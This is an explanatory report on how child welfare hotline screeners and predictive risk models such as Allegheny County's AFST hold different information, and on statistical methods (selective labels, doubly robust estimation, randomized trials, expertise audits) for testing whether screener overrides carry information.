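# Information asymmetry between child welfare caseworkers and predictive risk models

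## How a report is screened and what each side can see

Child protection agencies in the United States receive more than four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect, called referrals, each year. They either screen a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. In federal fiscal year 2023 agencies screened in 47.5 percent of referrals, about 2.1 million, according to state data relayed by Child Welfare Monitor, a blog on child welfare policy. (The count includes referrals that went to an "alternative response" instead of a full investigation.) The screener, who may be a single worker, a supervisor or a whole team, usually decides based on a phone call and any records the agency has on the family.

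In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a risk score alongside the phone call and the files to screen referrals. The tool that produces the score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), grew out of two years of work on how the county could use existing data when a referral arrives, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The AFST is a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a referred child is to experience some later event. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes it as the first such model used in hotline screening.

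Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that two parties to a decision hold different information. The screener hears what the caller alleges today, while the model's score is based on the family's past. When the allegation and the score conflict, someone has to decide which to follow, and it matters a good deal whether a screener who overrides the score is acting on real information.

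### From the call to the decision

In an invented referral, a school nurse calls the county hotline on a Tuesday morning about Daniel, a six-year-old who has come to school hungry four days in a row. He has told her that his mother's new boyfriend moved in last month and that nobody gets up in the mornings. There is a baby at home. The nurse adds that she phoned the mother on Monday and could hardly follow what she was saying.

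The screener records details of the incident, the children, the person the nurse suspects and anyone else in the home. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, its screening unit then checks these details with the caller and against official data, adds household members the caller left out, and matches the names to the county's data warehouse. The screener generates the risk score only when the entry is complete. Scores run from 1 to 20, with 20 being the highest predicted risk. In this example, Daniel's referral gets a 16.

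The screener decides whether the report about Daniel justifies an investigation, and the investigator determines whether anyone has neglected him. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, describe the agency's duty as one to respond wherever there is significant suspicion that a child is in present or impending danger, so the screener does not need proof. Pennsylvania law lets counties choose whether to screen in or dismiss "general protective services" referrals, and Daniel's would be one of these. Such referrals range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, while physical and sexual abuse go down a separate track that the AFST does not score, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*.

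Allegheny's intake staff do all this quickly. The county says they make more than 80 screening decisions a day, while Erin Dalton, who directs the department, has put the number at 14,000 to 16,000 a year. These figures may count different things, since 80 a day all year round would come to about 29,000. On either figure, Daniel's referral is one of dozens that day. Wrongly screening out a referral leaves a child in danger, and wrongly screening one in puts a family through an intrusive investigation for nothing.

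### How a risk score is made

Developers build a predictive risk model from referrals old enough that what happened afterwards is on record. For each referral, they assemble the family's recorded contact with child protection and other public services as it stood on the day of the call. They leave out anything later, because the model would otherwise learn from information that no screener could have had at the time. Allegheny's first version drew on nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and 800 items of data about them.

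The developers also have to choose what the model should predict. They would like to predict serious harm to a child, but the worst harms are too rare, and too often hidden, to train a model on. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, an explainer on the North Carolina legislature's website, says that developers typically pick outcomes that are common enough to measure reliably and that people accept as markers of harm, such as repeat reports or entry into foster care. It advises testing the finished model against injuries and deaths, which the model was not trained to predict. Allegheny at first predicted both repeat referrals and removals from home. It dropped repeat referrals because a high score for them could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, leaving the model to predict whether a court would order the child's removal within two years.

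*X* is the administrative history and *Y* is the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if a court orders a removal within two years and *Y* = 0 if it doesn't. Training finds the rule that best links *X* to *Y* across the old referrals. The model then uses that rule to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability of removal given that history, for any new family. For Daniel the estimate might be 0.14. The usual way to turn these estimates into scores is to rank past referrals from the lowest estimate to the highest and divide them into twenty equal groups. A score of 20 then means the top 5 percent, and Daniel's 16 means that his estimate is higher than roughly three quarters of the others. Because the score is a rank, a child with a 20 is not twice as likely to enter foster care as a child with a 10. The true ratio could be much larger, and it can't be calculated from the scores alone.

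### The call, the file and the time to read it

*Z* stands for the current allegation and its context: the four hungry mornings, the boyfriend's arrival, the mother's speech on the phone, and the caller being a nurse who sees the boy every day. None of this is in any database when the score appears. The *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* similarly distinguishes hotline assessments, which rely on new information from the reporting party, from models, which bring out patterns in data the agency already has.

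So far, the screener has *Z* and the model has *X*, and public descriptions of the problem often stop there. When the Administration for Children and Families, the agency within the US health department that oversees child welfare funding, announced new federal money for predictive tools, its head said that caseworkers decide "often under significant pressure and without complete information" (ACF, 2026). Such descriptions could suggest that the screener cannot see the family's file.

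In the places researchers have studied most closely, screeners could already look up much of what the models use. Before the AFST existed, Allegheny's screeners could open historical records from child protection and other services, and the county required them to review what was relevant before deciding. Screeners in the Colorado sites could likewise look up most of what their models use. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners lacked a way to "efficiently access, review and make meaning of all available records". The model's advantage is in using the records rather than in having access to them. Daniel's screener can find four earlier referrals on his mother, an investigation that came to nothing, and some contact with a treatment service. With a queue building up, she will probably read the latest entry and skim the rest, and a colleague might skim different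 parts. The model processes every item almost instantly and uses the same weights for every family.

Some evidence suggests that consistent weighting helps. California researchers compared a model built only from child protection records with the risk assessment form that the state's workers filled in by hand. According to the Allegheny department's summary, 74.9 percent of the children in the model's top 7 percent went into foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group whom the form rated highest. The gap was proportionally wider for later substantiated abuse, at 33.0 percent compared with 12.8 percent. However, the study compared the model only with a short form, so it does not show how well a screener who could both read the records and talk to the caller would have done.

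The county reports that before it had the tool, its screeners screened in almost half of the lowest-risk referrals and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here is the model's estimate, so the figures show how often screeners and the model would have disagreed. The county attributes this to the unmanageable records and to inconsistency between workers. But treating every disagreement as a mistake assumes that nothing in the calls justified the screener's decision, which is in dispute.

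Once the screener can open the file, she can use both *X* and *Z*, while the model has only *X*. With a week for each referral and a perfect memory, she would have little use for a score. In practice, she has all of *Z* but only a hurried impression of *X*. This affects how to interpret an override, a decision that goes against the score or a default tied to it. Suppose Daniel's screener thinks 16 is too low because the mother has four earlier referrals. She has added no information, since the model already counted them. She would be adding information if her reason were that the mother was incoherent on Monday, which was never in the model's data.

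### What it takes for the pair to do better

Researchers call it complementarity when a human and a model together decide better than either would alone. The screener can improve on the score only if two things are true.

The call has to carry predictive information that the records lack, so that P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *Z*) differs from P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) for at least some families. Information that bears on the decision and is available to the screener but not the model is called unobservables, because the model, or a researcher with only the model's data, can't observe it. Among families with the same history, the screener also has to screen in reports more often when *Z* raises the risk and less often when *Z* lowers it.

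An invented example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose 100 referrals have the same score, 20 of them will end in a removal, and the agency can investigate 40. Because the scores are equal, the model can't help the screener choose, and a random 40 would include about 8 of the 20. In 40 of the referrals, the caller describes something worrying, and 14 of those will end in a removal. The other 60 calls are milder, and 6 of those will. A screener who picks the 40 worrying calls reaches 14 of the 20. One who misjudges the calls and picks all 40 from the milder group reaches about 4, fewer than a random selection would. If worrying and milder calls led to removals equally often, even a careful screener who chose between them would do no better on average than random selection.

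A screener could plausibly judge the riskier of two calls to be the safer one. A fluent, distressed caller may sway her strongly even if fluency and distress predict very little, and a vague report from a reluctant relative may be the more worrying one. Experience might teach her to tell the difference, but she rarely learns what happened to the families she screened out, so she could misread the same cue for years.

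The two conditions also don't guarantee a better result overall. A screener who reads every call correctly can still lose the gain by misjudging the history, because when she overrides the score to account for *Z*, her own hurried weighing of *X* also affects the decision. The score also has to improve on what she would have decided without it. All of this is hard to measure outside an invented example, partly because some outcomes are recorded only, or mainly, for families the agency chose to investigate, a problem known as selective labels.

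### A forecast and a legal judgement

The calculation above also used removal within two years to judge screening decisions, which is often not quite the right measure. Another hypothetical family has had eleven referrals in six years and two earlier spells of foster care. A neighbour rings to say that the fifteen-year-old smokes on the front steps and that the yard is full of rubbish. The family's history produces a risk score of 19. The screener finds nothing in the allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse or neglect, so she screens it out. Eighteen months later, after something quite different happens, a court removes one of the children.

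The forecast was good, and the screener applied the law correctly. This is target mismatch, a difference between what the model predicts and what the screener has to judge. In StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, Jason Baron, a Duke University economist who studies these models, explains that a high score means the model gives the child a very high likelihood of removal two years later, and is not an instruction to remove anyone now. Yet an analyst who checks overrides against removals will count this override as an error. The reverse can also happen. When a serious first allegation concerns a family with an almost empty file, the score may be low, but the screener has the same duty to respond.

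A long history is itself some evidence of present danger, however, and where the law gives a county discretion, as Pennsylvania's does for neglect referrals, a high long-run risk may be a good reason to visit. The mismatch is therefore a matter of degree, and it will be largest where the legal definition gives the screener the least discretion.

Coston and colleagues identify a further mismatch, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the outcome. A model trained in the standard way estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under the agency's past practice, but a screener wants E[*Y*⁰ | *X*], the expected outcome if nobody investigates. (Their *X* also includes details of the call, and their *Y* is a new referral within six months.) The two differ for families whom investigation has tended to help. These families look safe in the records because they were investigated, so the standard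 model underestimates their risk without an investigation. A screener who decides not to investigate because of the low score would withhold the help that kept the score low.

Most American agencies still assess risk with forms that workers complete by hand, according to ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that a handful have adopted predictive models. That may change, because ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037, offered $6 million for ten three-year pilots and included hotline intake among the uses it sought. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the recipients as eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Only some of the pilots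 will deal with hotline calls.

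## Allegheny County: the call, the records and the score

Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), which the county commissioned to evaluate how it introduced the AFST, describes four sources that screeners use when a referral comes in. Screeners question the caller, check the child welfare case system (KIDS), search the county's wider data warehouse through a program called ClientView, and look in court and jail databases. They also speak to people such as teachers and doctors, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

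Screeners varied in how much of this they did. In interviews just before the launch in 2016, they told Hornby Zeller Associates that they checked KIDS for every referral. Some searched the data warehouse for nearly every report, and others for fewer than half. A ClientView search usually took 10 to 15 minutes, but could take an hour or several for a family with a long history. Some of the results were out of date, such as an old address, and one screener pointed out that staff, unlike the tool, can recognise a stale entry.

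The screener can also have someone visit the home before she decides, which the county calls a field screen. Until August 2016, the county required one before dismissing any general protective services referral that involved a child aged six or younger. When it introduced the AFST, it lowered that age to three, added a few other triggers, and let screeners ask for a visit whenever they wanted to know more. After that, about 10 percent of referrals went to the field-screening unit, mostly because they involved a child under four. In Daniel's case, the baby at home would probably trigger a visit, and the visitor might learn things the screener couldn't get from the nurse or the file.

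Before the AFST, screeners gathered information and supervisors decided. Now the screener makes a recommendation, which the supervisor approves or changes, and both see the score. The screener also rates risk and safety herself. The system locks her ratings once she has viewed the score, so the county has a record of what she thought beforehand. One screener complained about the lock.

### What goes into the score

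Version 1 of the model ran from August 2016 to November 2018, and version 2 replaced it that December. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the methodology report for version 2, lists the changes.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare, jail and juvenile probation records | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioural health records | Yes | Yes, but far fewer items |
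| Public benefit records | Yes | No |
| Birth records | No | Yes |
| Type of current allegation | No | Yes, as coded categories |
| The caller's account in words | No | No |
| Outcome predicted | Removal and repeat referral | Removal only |

The developers dropped the benefit records and most of the behavioural health items because the county's systems had changed how they recorded this information, so new data no longer matched the data used to build the model. Version 2 added birth records, which include details such as the parents' ages and education, and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had said in 2017, before this addition, that the tool used only data that screeners could already access.

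Version 2 does use a little information from the call. The developers thought that leaving the allegation out of version 1 might have made the score less believable to screeners, who had long relied heavily on allegations. So version 2 has fourteen yes-or-no flags for the current allegation, including neglect, truancy, inadequate home and caregiver substance abuse. Daniel's referral would set the neglect flag. If the screener recorded the mother's confused phone call as suspected drug use, the referral would also set the substance abuse flag. But the flags include none of the detail that the screener knows. A boy who comes to school hungry and a toddler left alone overnight could both be recorded as neglect.

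The call also affects the score by supplying names. The model has separate variables for the child, other children, parents, the alleged perpetrator and anyone else on the referral. If the nurse knows the boyfriend's name and the screener finds him in the warehouse, his jail or child protection record can count towards the score. That record is left out if nobody asks who lives in the home, so a good follow-up question improves the information available to both the screener and the model.

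Some records never reach the model. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that a person may have two identity numbers in the data warehouse, in which case the score can miss records filed under the second. State rules also require the county to delete unfounded reports after a little over a year, which removes them from the screener's search too. In April 2017, about 10 percent of referrals got no score because the county had no more than basic demographic details on anyone involved.

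To build version 2, the developers cut 451 variables to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that discards variables that add little to the prediction. They trained the model on screened-in referrals from 2010 to 2014, so the score estimates how likely a removal is within two years if the agency investigates. The model scores every child on the referral, but the screener sees only the highest score, so the 16 on Daniel's referral might be the baby's. Version 1 was even harder to interpret because it showed the highest score that any child received from either of two models, so a 15 could mean a fairly high risk of removal or just that someone was likely to call again.

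Vaithianathan and colleagues measured how well the model ranks families by comparing pairs of referrals, one that ended in removal and one that didn't. With version 2, the referral that ended in removal had the higher score in 76 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. They had reported 77 to 78 percent for version 1, but this was too high because siblings could appear in both the training data and the test data. The county later put it at 70 percent. In the version 2 test data, courts removed about 55 percent of the children who scored 20, the highest score.

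The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2026 web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the target differently, stating that the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". A removal is a court's response to harm or danger, and much harm never reaches a court. Version 2 predicted removals, and a 2024 county paper still gave removal as the target, although there had been a third version by then. The 2026 page lists no data sources or version number, so it gives no reason to think the model now predicts harm directly.

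### The 27 and 48 percent

According to an earlier edition of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, before the launch screeners were screening out 27 percent of the cases the model would have rated highest-risk and screening in 48 percent of those it would have rated lowest-risk.

Since "risk" is the model's own estimate, the 27 percent includes both referrals that screeners dismissed because the call described nothing worrying and those they dismissed without opening the file.

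The children's later outcomes are better evidence because they don't depend on the model's score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, only 1 percent of the lowest-risk referrals that screeners sent for investigation led to a foster care placement within two years. This seems the stronger half of the county's case, because the agency investigated these families and could have found grounds for removal, and the screeners had presumably picked out the more worrying calls. Nearly all of these investigations were unnecessary if their only purpose was to find children whom a court would remove. But an investigator may also arrange help for a family, or establish that a child is safe after a report that anyone would have wanted to check.

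The evidence on the highest-risk children is weaker. Half of those the agency investigated entered foster care within two years, but screeners had chosen which children to investigate. If they dismissed the milder calls, the rate among the dismissed children might have been much lower. For the highest-risk children who were screened out, the county reports repeat referrals instead of foster care placements. Nine in ten were referred again within two years, compared with 53 percent of all screened-out children, so the model had clearly found families who would come back to the agency's attention. But a second call doesn't prove that the agency should have investigated the first. Custody disputes, for example, can produce repeated calls about the same thing, which was one reason the developers dropped repeat referrals as a target.

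Between April 2010 and May 2016, screeners screened in 48 percent of all general protective services referrals, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. If that figure is comparable with the 48 percent for families with reassuring records, those families were about as likely to face an investigation as the average family. That fits the county's complaint that screeners made too little use of the records. It would also be consistent with screeners believing that a clean record is poor evidence against a serious call, and the figures can't show whether they were right.

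### The default at the top of the scale

Under version 1, the county marked referrals with the highest scores on the removal model, 18 and above, as "mandatory screen-ins". It set the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse. The older web page said that the allegations in such a call "must be investigated", but in practice supervisors could override the default.

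From December 2016 to November 2018, screeners and supervisors overrode the default and screened the family out in 39 percent of flagged referrals, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. A later county paper cites research that put overrides at about a quarter, so the rate seems to depend on the period or the method of counting. During the first year, some of the scores on screen were wrong because of a technical fault.

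Supervisors would have investigated many of these families anyway, so the default changed the decision in fewer than the 61 percent of cases. Under version 1, they screened in 47 percent of referrals with high scores below the threshold, 42 percent of those with medium scores and 31 percent of those with low scores. If they would have screened in flagged referrals without a default at least as often as those with high scores below the threshold, the default raised the screen-in rate for flagged referrals by at most 14 percentage points.

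Before they had a score or a default, screeners screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in the other 73 percent, more than the 61 percent they screened in afterward. These figures don't show that screeners agreed with the model less once they could see it, and they probably didn't. The figures cover different years and may not define the top group in the same way. Screeners were also investigating a smaller share of all referrals under version 1, 41 percent compared with 48 percent earlier, after changes in state law had brought in more calls.

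Version 2 kept the default to screen in referrals that scored 18 to 20, if they included a child of 16 or younger. About 24 percent of referrals qualified, and a supervisor who wanted to screen one out had to justify it in writing. The county later added a default to screen out referrals that scored 10 or below if every child was at least 12, which covered about 4 percent. By April 2024 it had widened this second default to scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. When either default applies, the screener sees a label such as "high-risk protocol" but no number, so she can't tell an 18 from a 20. Daniel's score of 16 triggers neither default, so the screener would see it on a bar that runs from green to red.

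### After the screening decision

The score stays within the screening unit. The investigator who visits Daniel's home never sees it, nor does any later caseworker, and in 2019 the county said the courts had no access to it either. The ethicists who reviewed the tool before its launch had advised strict limits on who saw the scores, because a high score could stigmatise a family or lead a professional to look only for evidence that confirmed it.

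This also makes the tool easier to evaluate, because the score hasn't directly influenced an investigator's decision to open a case for services. But according to Hornby Zeller Associates, the investigator has access to the information that the screener collected from KIDS and ClientView. If a long record makes her more inclined to act, the family's history affects both the score and the outcome that researchers use to judge it. That could make the model look somewhat better at finding children in danger than it is.

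Two Stanford researchers, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, carried out the county's impact evaluations. The first compared about 31,000 children referred in the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The overall rate of investigation did not rise substantially. But a larger share of the investigated children either had a case opened or, if not, were referred again within 60 days, which suggests that screeners were choosing better. The evaluators found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent, but they studied only eleven, so they could have detected only a very large change.

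Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) reports that the share of screened-out children who were referred again within 60 days may have risen slightly, mostly among those aged four to six. Children of that age had just lost their guaranteed home visit. The evaluation wasn't designed to separate the effect of the visits from that of the score, but the pattern is what one would expect if screeners had been learning something useful from the visits that was in neither the call nor the records.

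The second evaluation, which the county summarises in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), compared the same earlier period with October 2019 to March 2021. Screeners had become less likely to screen in low-scoring children and substantially more likely to screen in high-scoring ones, so their decisions matched the model's ranking more closely. It is harder to tell whether they had also become better at identifying the children in most danger. Investigators opened cases for 20 percent fewer of the children they investigated, but the fall was 18.4 percent even on the abuse track, where the score is not used. The later period also included the first year of the pandemic.

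Removals in the six months after an investigation also fell, and the county counts this as a sign of better screening. The evaluators reason that if investigations reach the families they can help, fewer children will need to be removed later. In the first evaluation, by contrast, a rise in opened cases counted as success because it suggested that screeners were finding more children who needed help. Each reading is reasonable by itself, but together they mean that either more or less intervention after an investigation can count in the tool's favour, depending on whether one expects an investigation to detect danger or to prevent it.

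## How to test whether an override carries information

Allegheny's screeners and supervisors overrode the default in 39 percent of flagged referrals during the tool's first two years. That rate doesn't show how good their judgment was, because a screener may override the score when she has information the model lacks, when she cares about an outcome other than the one the model predicts, or when she has made a mistake.

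Suppose a referral scores 19, largely because of the father's record, and the caller mentions that he moved abroad in the spring. The score reflects the record but not the move, so a screener who screens the referral out is using information the model lacks. With the fifteen-year-old who smokes on the front steps, the screener's objective differed from the model's, since the screener was applying a legal definition and not forecasting a removal. Another screener might just want fewer investigations than the county's threshold implies.

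A decision can also depend on its personal consequences for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. Allegheny requires a written justification for overriding the default, which may likewise lead some supervisors to follow the default against their own judgement.

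Mistakes include misreading the family's history, bias against some kinds of family, and overreaction to recent events. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that the less accurate bail judges in one large American city detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A screener might react the same way in the week after a child's death makes the news.

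An override rate only counts decisions, so it can't show whether caseworkers overrode the model because they had extra information, had different objectives or made a mistake. Even with outcome data, researchers need some assumptions to tell these apart, because they don't know what decision makers want or what they can see. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out the conditions under which researchers can identify systematic prediction mistakes in settings such as bail and medical diagnosis.

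### Two hundred referrals with the same score

Suppose 200 referrals all score 19. In 40 of them, a child will be harmed if nobody investigates. Screeners override the score in 50 of the 200 and screen those families out.

If 40 of 200 children are harmed and screeners override the model in 50 of the 200 cases at random, about 10 of the harmed children will be among the 50. If the calls carry information and the screeners hear it, the number might be 3. Chance alone would produce 3 or fewer less than one time in a hundred. If the screeners misread the calls, the number might be 16. The override rate is 25 percent in all three scenarios, so it can't distinguish between them.

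The agency's data show which children were removed, not which came to harm, and removals depend partly on the screening decision. Suppose the agency would record a removal for each of the 40 children if it investigated, and that screening a family out halves the chance of a recorded removal, because the agency then learns of the danger only if somebody calls again.

| How screeners choose the 50 | Children who come to harm among the 50 | Removals recorded among the 50 screened out | Removals recorded among the 150 screened in |
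|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 5 (10%) | 30 (20%) |
| By hearing the calls well | 3 | 1 or 2 (3%) | 37 (25%) |
| By misreading the calls | 16 | 8 (16%) | 24 (16%) |

The random overrides now look informed because the screened-out families have half the removal rate of the screened-in ones. The screeners who misread the calls look harmless because the missing removals happen to cancel out their bad choices.

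This is the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where researchers see whether a defendant misses a court date only if the judge released him. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* that in child welfare, an investigation has a result only if somebody screened the call in. Removals are a milder case, since a screened-out family can still come back through a later referral. As the example shows, that can be enough to reverse the conclusion.

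An investigation can also change what happens to the child. Suppose the analyst has a perfect record of injuries to all the children, investigated or not, and that investigating prevents half of the injuries that would otherwise occur. With random overrides, 10 of the 50 screened-out children are injured (20 percent), compared with 15 of the 150 screened-in children (10 percent). The overrides look worse than chance only because investigating protected the screened-in children. Whether the bias makes the screeners look better or worse than they are therefore depends on which outcome the analyst uses.

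Both problems can arise together. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a decision maker whose published model changes the population's behaviour, and who then sees outcomes only for the people accepted. It treats training the next model on the accepted cases alone as the naive solution. Allegheny would face a version of this problem if it retrained the AFST on referrals from after August 2016, when screeners could already see a score.

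Selective labels can also distort the score itself. Version 2 of the AFST was trained only on screened-in referrals. If screeners investigated families with clean records mainly when the call was alarming, removals would be unusually common among the families they investigated, and the model would learn to rate a clean record as riskier than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this mechanism in models that use heart tracings to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors decide whom to test partly from information that isn't in the tracing, so a tracing with no sign of disease can become associated with higher risk among tested patients but not among untested ones. A screener who distrusts a high score for a family with a clean record might therefore be correcting for a bias in the training data, whether or not they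 learned anything special from the call.

### Estimating what happens without an investigation

Only screened-out families directly show *Y*⁰, the outcome if nobody investigates. Coston and colleagues use three assumptions to estimate it for everyone else.

- **Consistency:** the outcome on record for a screened-out family is its outcome without an investigation, and investigating one family doesn't affect another.
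- **Exchangeability:** among families with the same recorded details *X*, the decision to investigate is unrelated to *Y*⁰.
- **Positivity:** every kind of family has some chance of being screened out.

Under these assumptions, a model trained only on screened-out referrals estimates the risk without an investigation for any family. Call its estimate *s*₀(*X*). To check a model against all referrals, the researchers also estimate π(*X*), the probability that a screener screens in a family with details *X*. They then average this quantity, where *T* is 1 for a screened-in referral and 0 for a screened-out one:

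*s*₀(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − π(*X*))] × (*Y* − *s*₀(*X*))

The second part is zero for a screened-in family, leaving only the model's estimate. For a screened-out family, it corrects the estimate by the model's error. The correction gives more weight to families that screeners rarely screen out, because each one represents many similar families that were investigated. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the average is accurate in large samples if either *s*₀ or π is correct.

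The researchers applied the doubly robust check to more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. They used new referrals as the outcome because a removal after an investigation can't show what would have happened without the investigation. A standard model looked better than one trained on screened-out referrals when both were judged in the usual way, against the outcomes the agency recorded. The doubly robust check reversed that ranking and showed the standard model underestimated risk. The researchers then tested both models on a different task, ranking investigated families by how likely a child was to be placed outside the home. Given one family with a later placement and one without, the standard model ranked the family with the placement higher 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 62 percent for the model trained on screened-out referrals.

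That is good evidence about how to build a score, but the method is a poor way to test overrides. In the example of 200 referrals, the screeners screen out a quarter, so each screened-out family counts four times. If they chose at random, the 10 harmed children among those families count as 40, which is correct. If they chose well, only 3 of the children are harmed, and the estimate falls to 12. The better the screeners are at recognizing danger in a call, the more the estimate understates the risk. Assuming exchangeability amounts to assuming that overrides carry no information beyond *X*, which is what the test is supposed to determine.

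Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but they defend it by arguing that their data capture most of what screeners use. Their *X* contained over 1,000 items, including the types of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. An analyst with data like these could check whether overridden referrals had a lower estimated risk than others with the same AFST score. That would show whether screeners were using information that they had recorded but the score had left out, though not whether they were using information they had never recorded.

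Holstein and colleagues explain that standard corrections for selective labels rely on the assumption that humans have no relevant information beyond the model's data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that these corrections often fail even when this assumption holds, and proposes learning from the cases on which experts agree.

Without the assumption, researchers can usually estimate only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for certain measures of error when the decision maker sees more than the recorded data. It gets a single answer only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded details, and that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being observed. With no assumptions at all, the range can be too wide to be useful. If 3 of the 50 screened-out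 children come to harm, and nobody knows what would have happened to the other 150 without an investigation, the total number harmed if none were investigated could be anywhere from 3 to 153.

### Letting chance fill in the missing outcomes

Angelova and colleagues had the same problem of missing outcomes in their study of bail decisions, but could overcome much of it because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. The judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation, and could override it. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed a new offence if released. But strict and lenient judges received similar mixes of defendants, so the behaviour of those whom lenient judges released gives some idea of how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers compared misconduct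 across judges with different release rates, and extrapolated to estimate what would happen if a judge released them all.

They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, which accounts for one difference in objectives, how many people to release. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm at that higher release rate. If her misconduct rate is different, she must be ranking defendants differently.

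Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random. Without the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

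A judge who beats the algorithm may have private information, or she may just be weighing the recorded facts better. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers built another model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The skilled judges did better than the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they were adding something useful that wasn't in the data. The less skilled judges did worse than the predictions, so whatever they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is unusually relevant to screeners.

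Using the same approach at a hotline would require that calls reach screeners roughly at random and that screeners differ enough in how often they investigate. A queue might assign calls randomly, but a team that decides together would not. The bigger obstacle is that the legal test screeners apply differs from the outcome the AFST predicts. In that city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which the algorithm also predicted.

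An agency can also run an experiment in which a computer randomly decides, for each referral, whether the screener sees the score. Families in the two groups will then be alike on average, both in their records and in what callers said about them, so the analyst doesn't have to assume exchangeability. She still has to assume that screeners don't apply what they learn from referrals with scores to those without, and that the agency measures outcomes the same way for both groups.

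Removals would fail that last requirement. If seeing the score led screeners to investigate more families, the agency would find more grounds for removal even if children were no worse off. It is safer to use an outcome that is recorded whatever the screener decides, such as hospital visits, which researchers used in the Colorado trial. But much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, and an investigator may cause one by telling a parent to take the child to a doctor.

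The comparison has to include every referral in each group, because looking only at overrides would again mean comparing families that screeners selected. Including every referral makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose seeing the score changes one decision in ten, and for those families the change cuts the rate of harm from 20 percent to 10 percent. Across the whole group, the rate falls only from 20 to 19 percent. A trial would need about 25,000 referrals in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, which is more than three years of Allegheny's calls.

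Randomising access to the score would show whether screeners decide better with it, but not whether their overrides improve on the score, because nobody in the trial follows the score automatically. To find that out, a county could investigate a random half of the families that screeners wanted to screen out. In the example, investigators would visit 25 of the 50 and find about 5 children in danger if the overrides were random, or 1 or 2 if they were informed. This would put 25 families through intrusive visits that a screener had thought unnecessary, and the result would still depend on investigators recognising danger.

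### Swapping decisions between matching cases

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that works with ordinary records and needs no random assignment. They reason that someone can have valuable information and still make worse predictions than an algorithm, so comparing overall accuracy would miss what that person adds.

The test compares cases that the model can't distinguish. If two patients have identical data and a doctor admits only one of them, her choice must reflect either something outside the data or chance. If it was chance, swapping the two decisions should do no harm on average.

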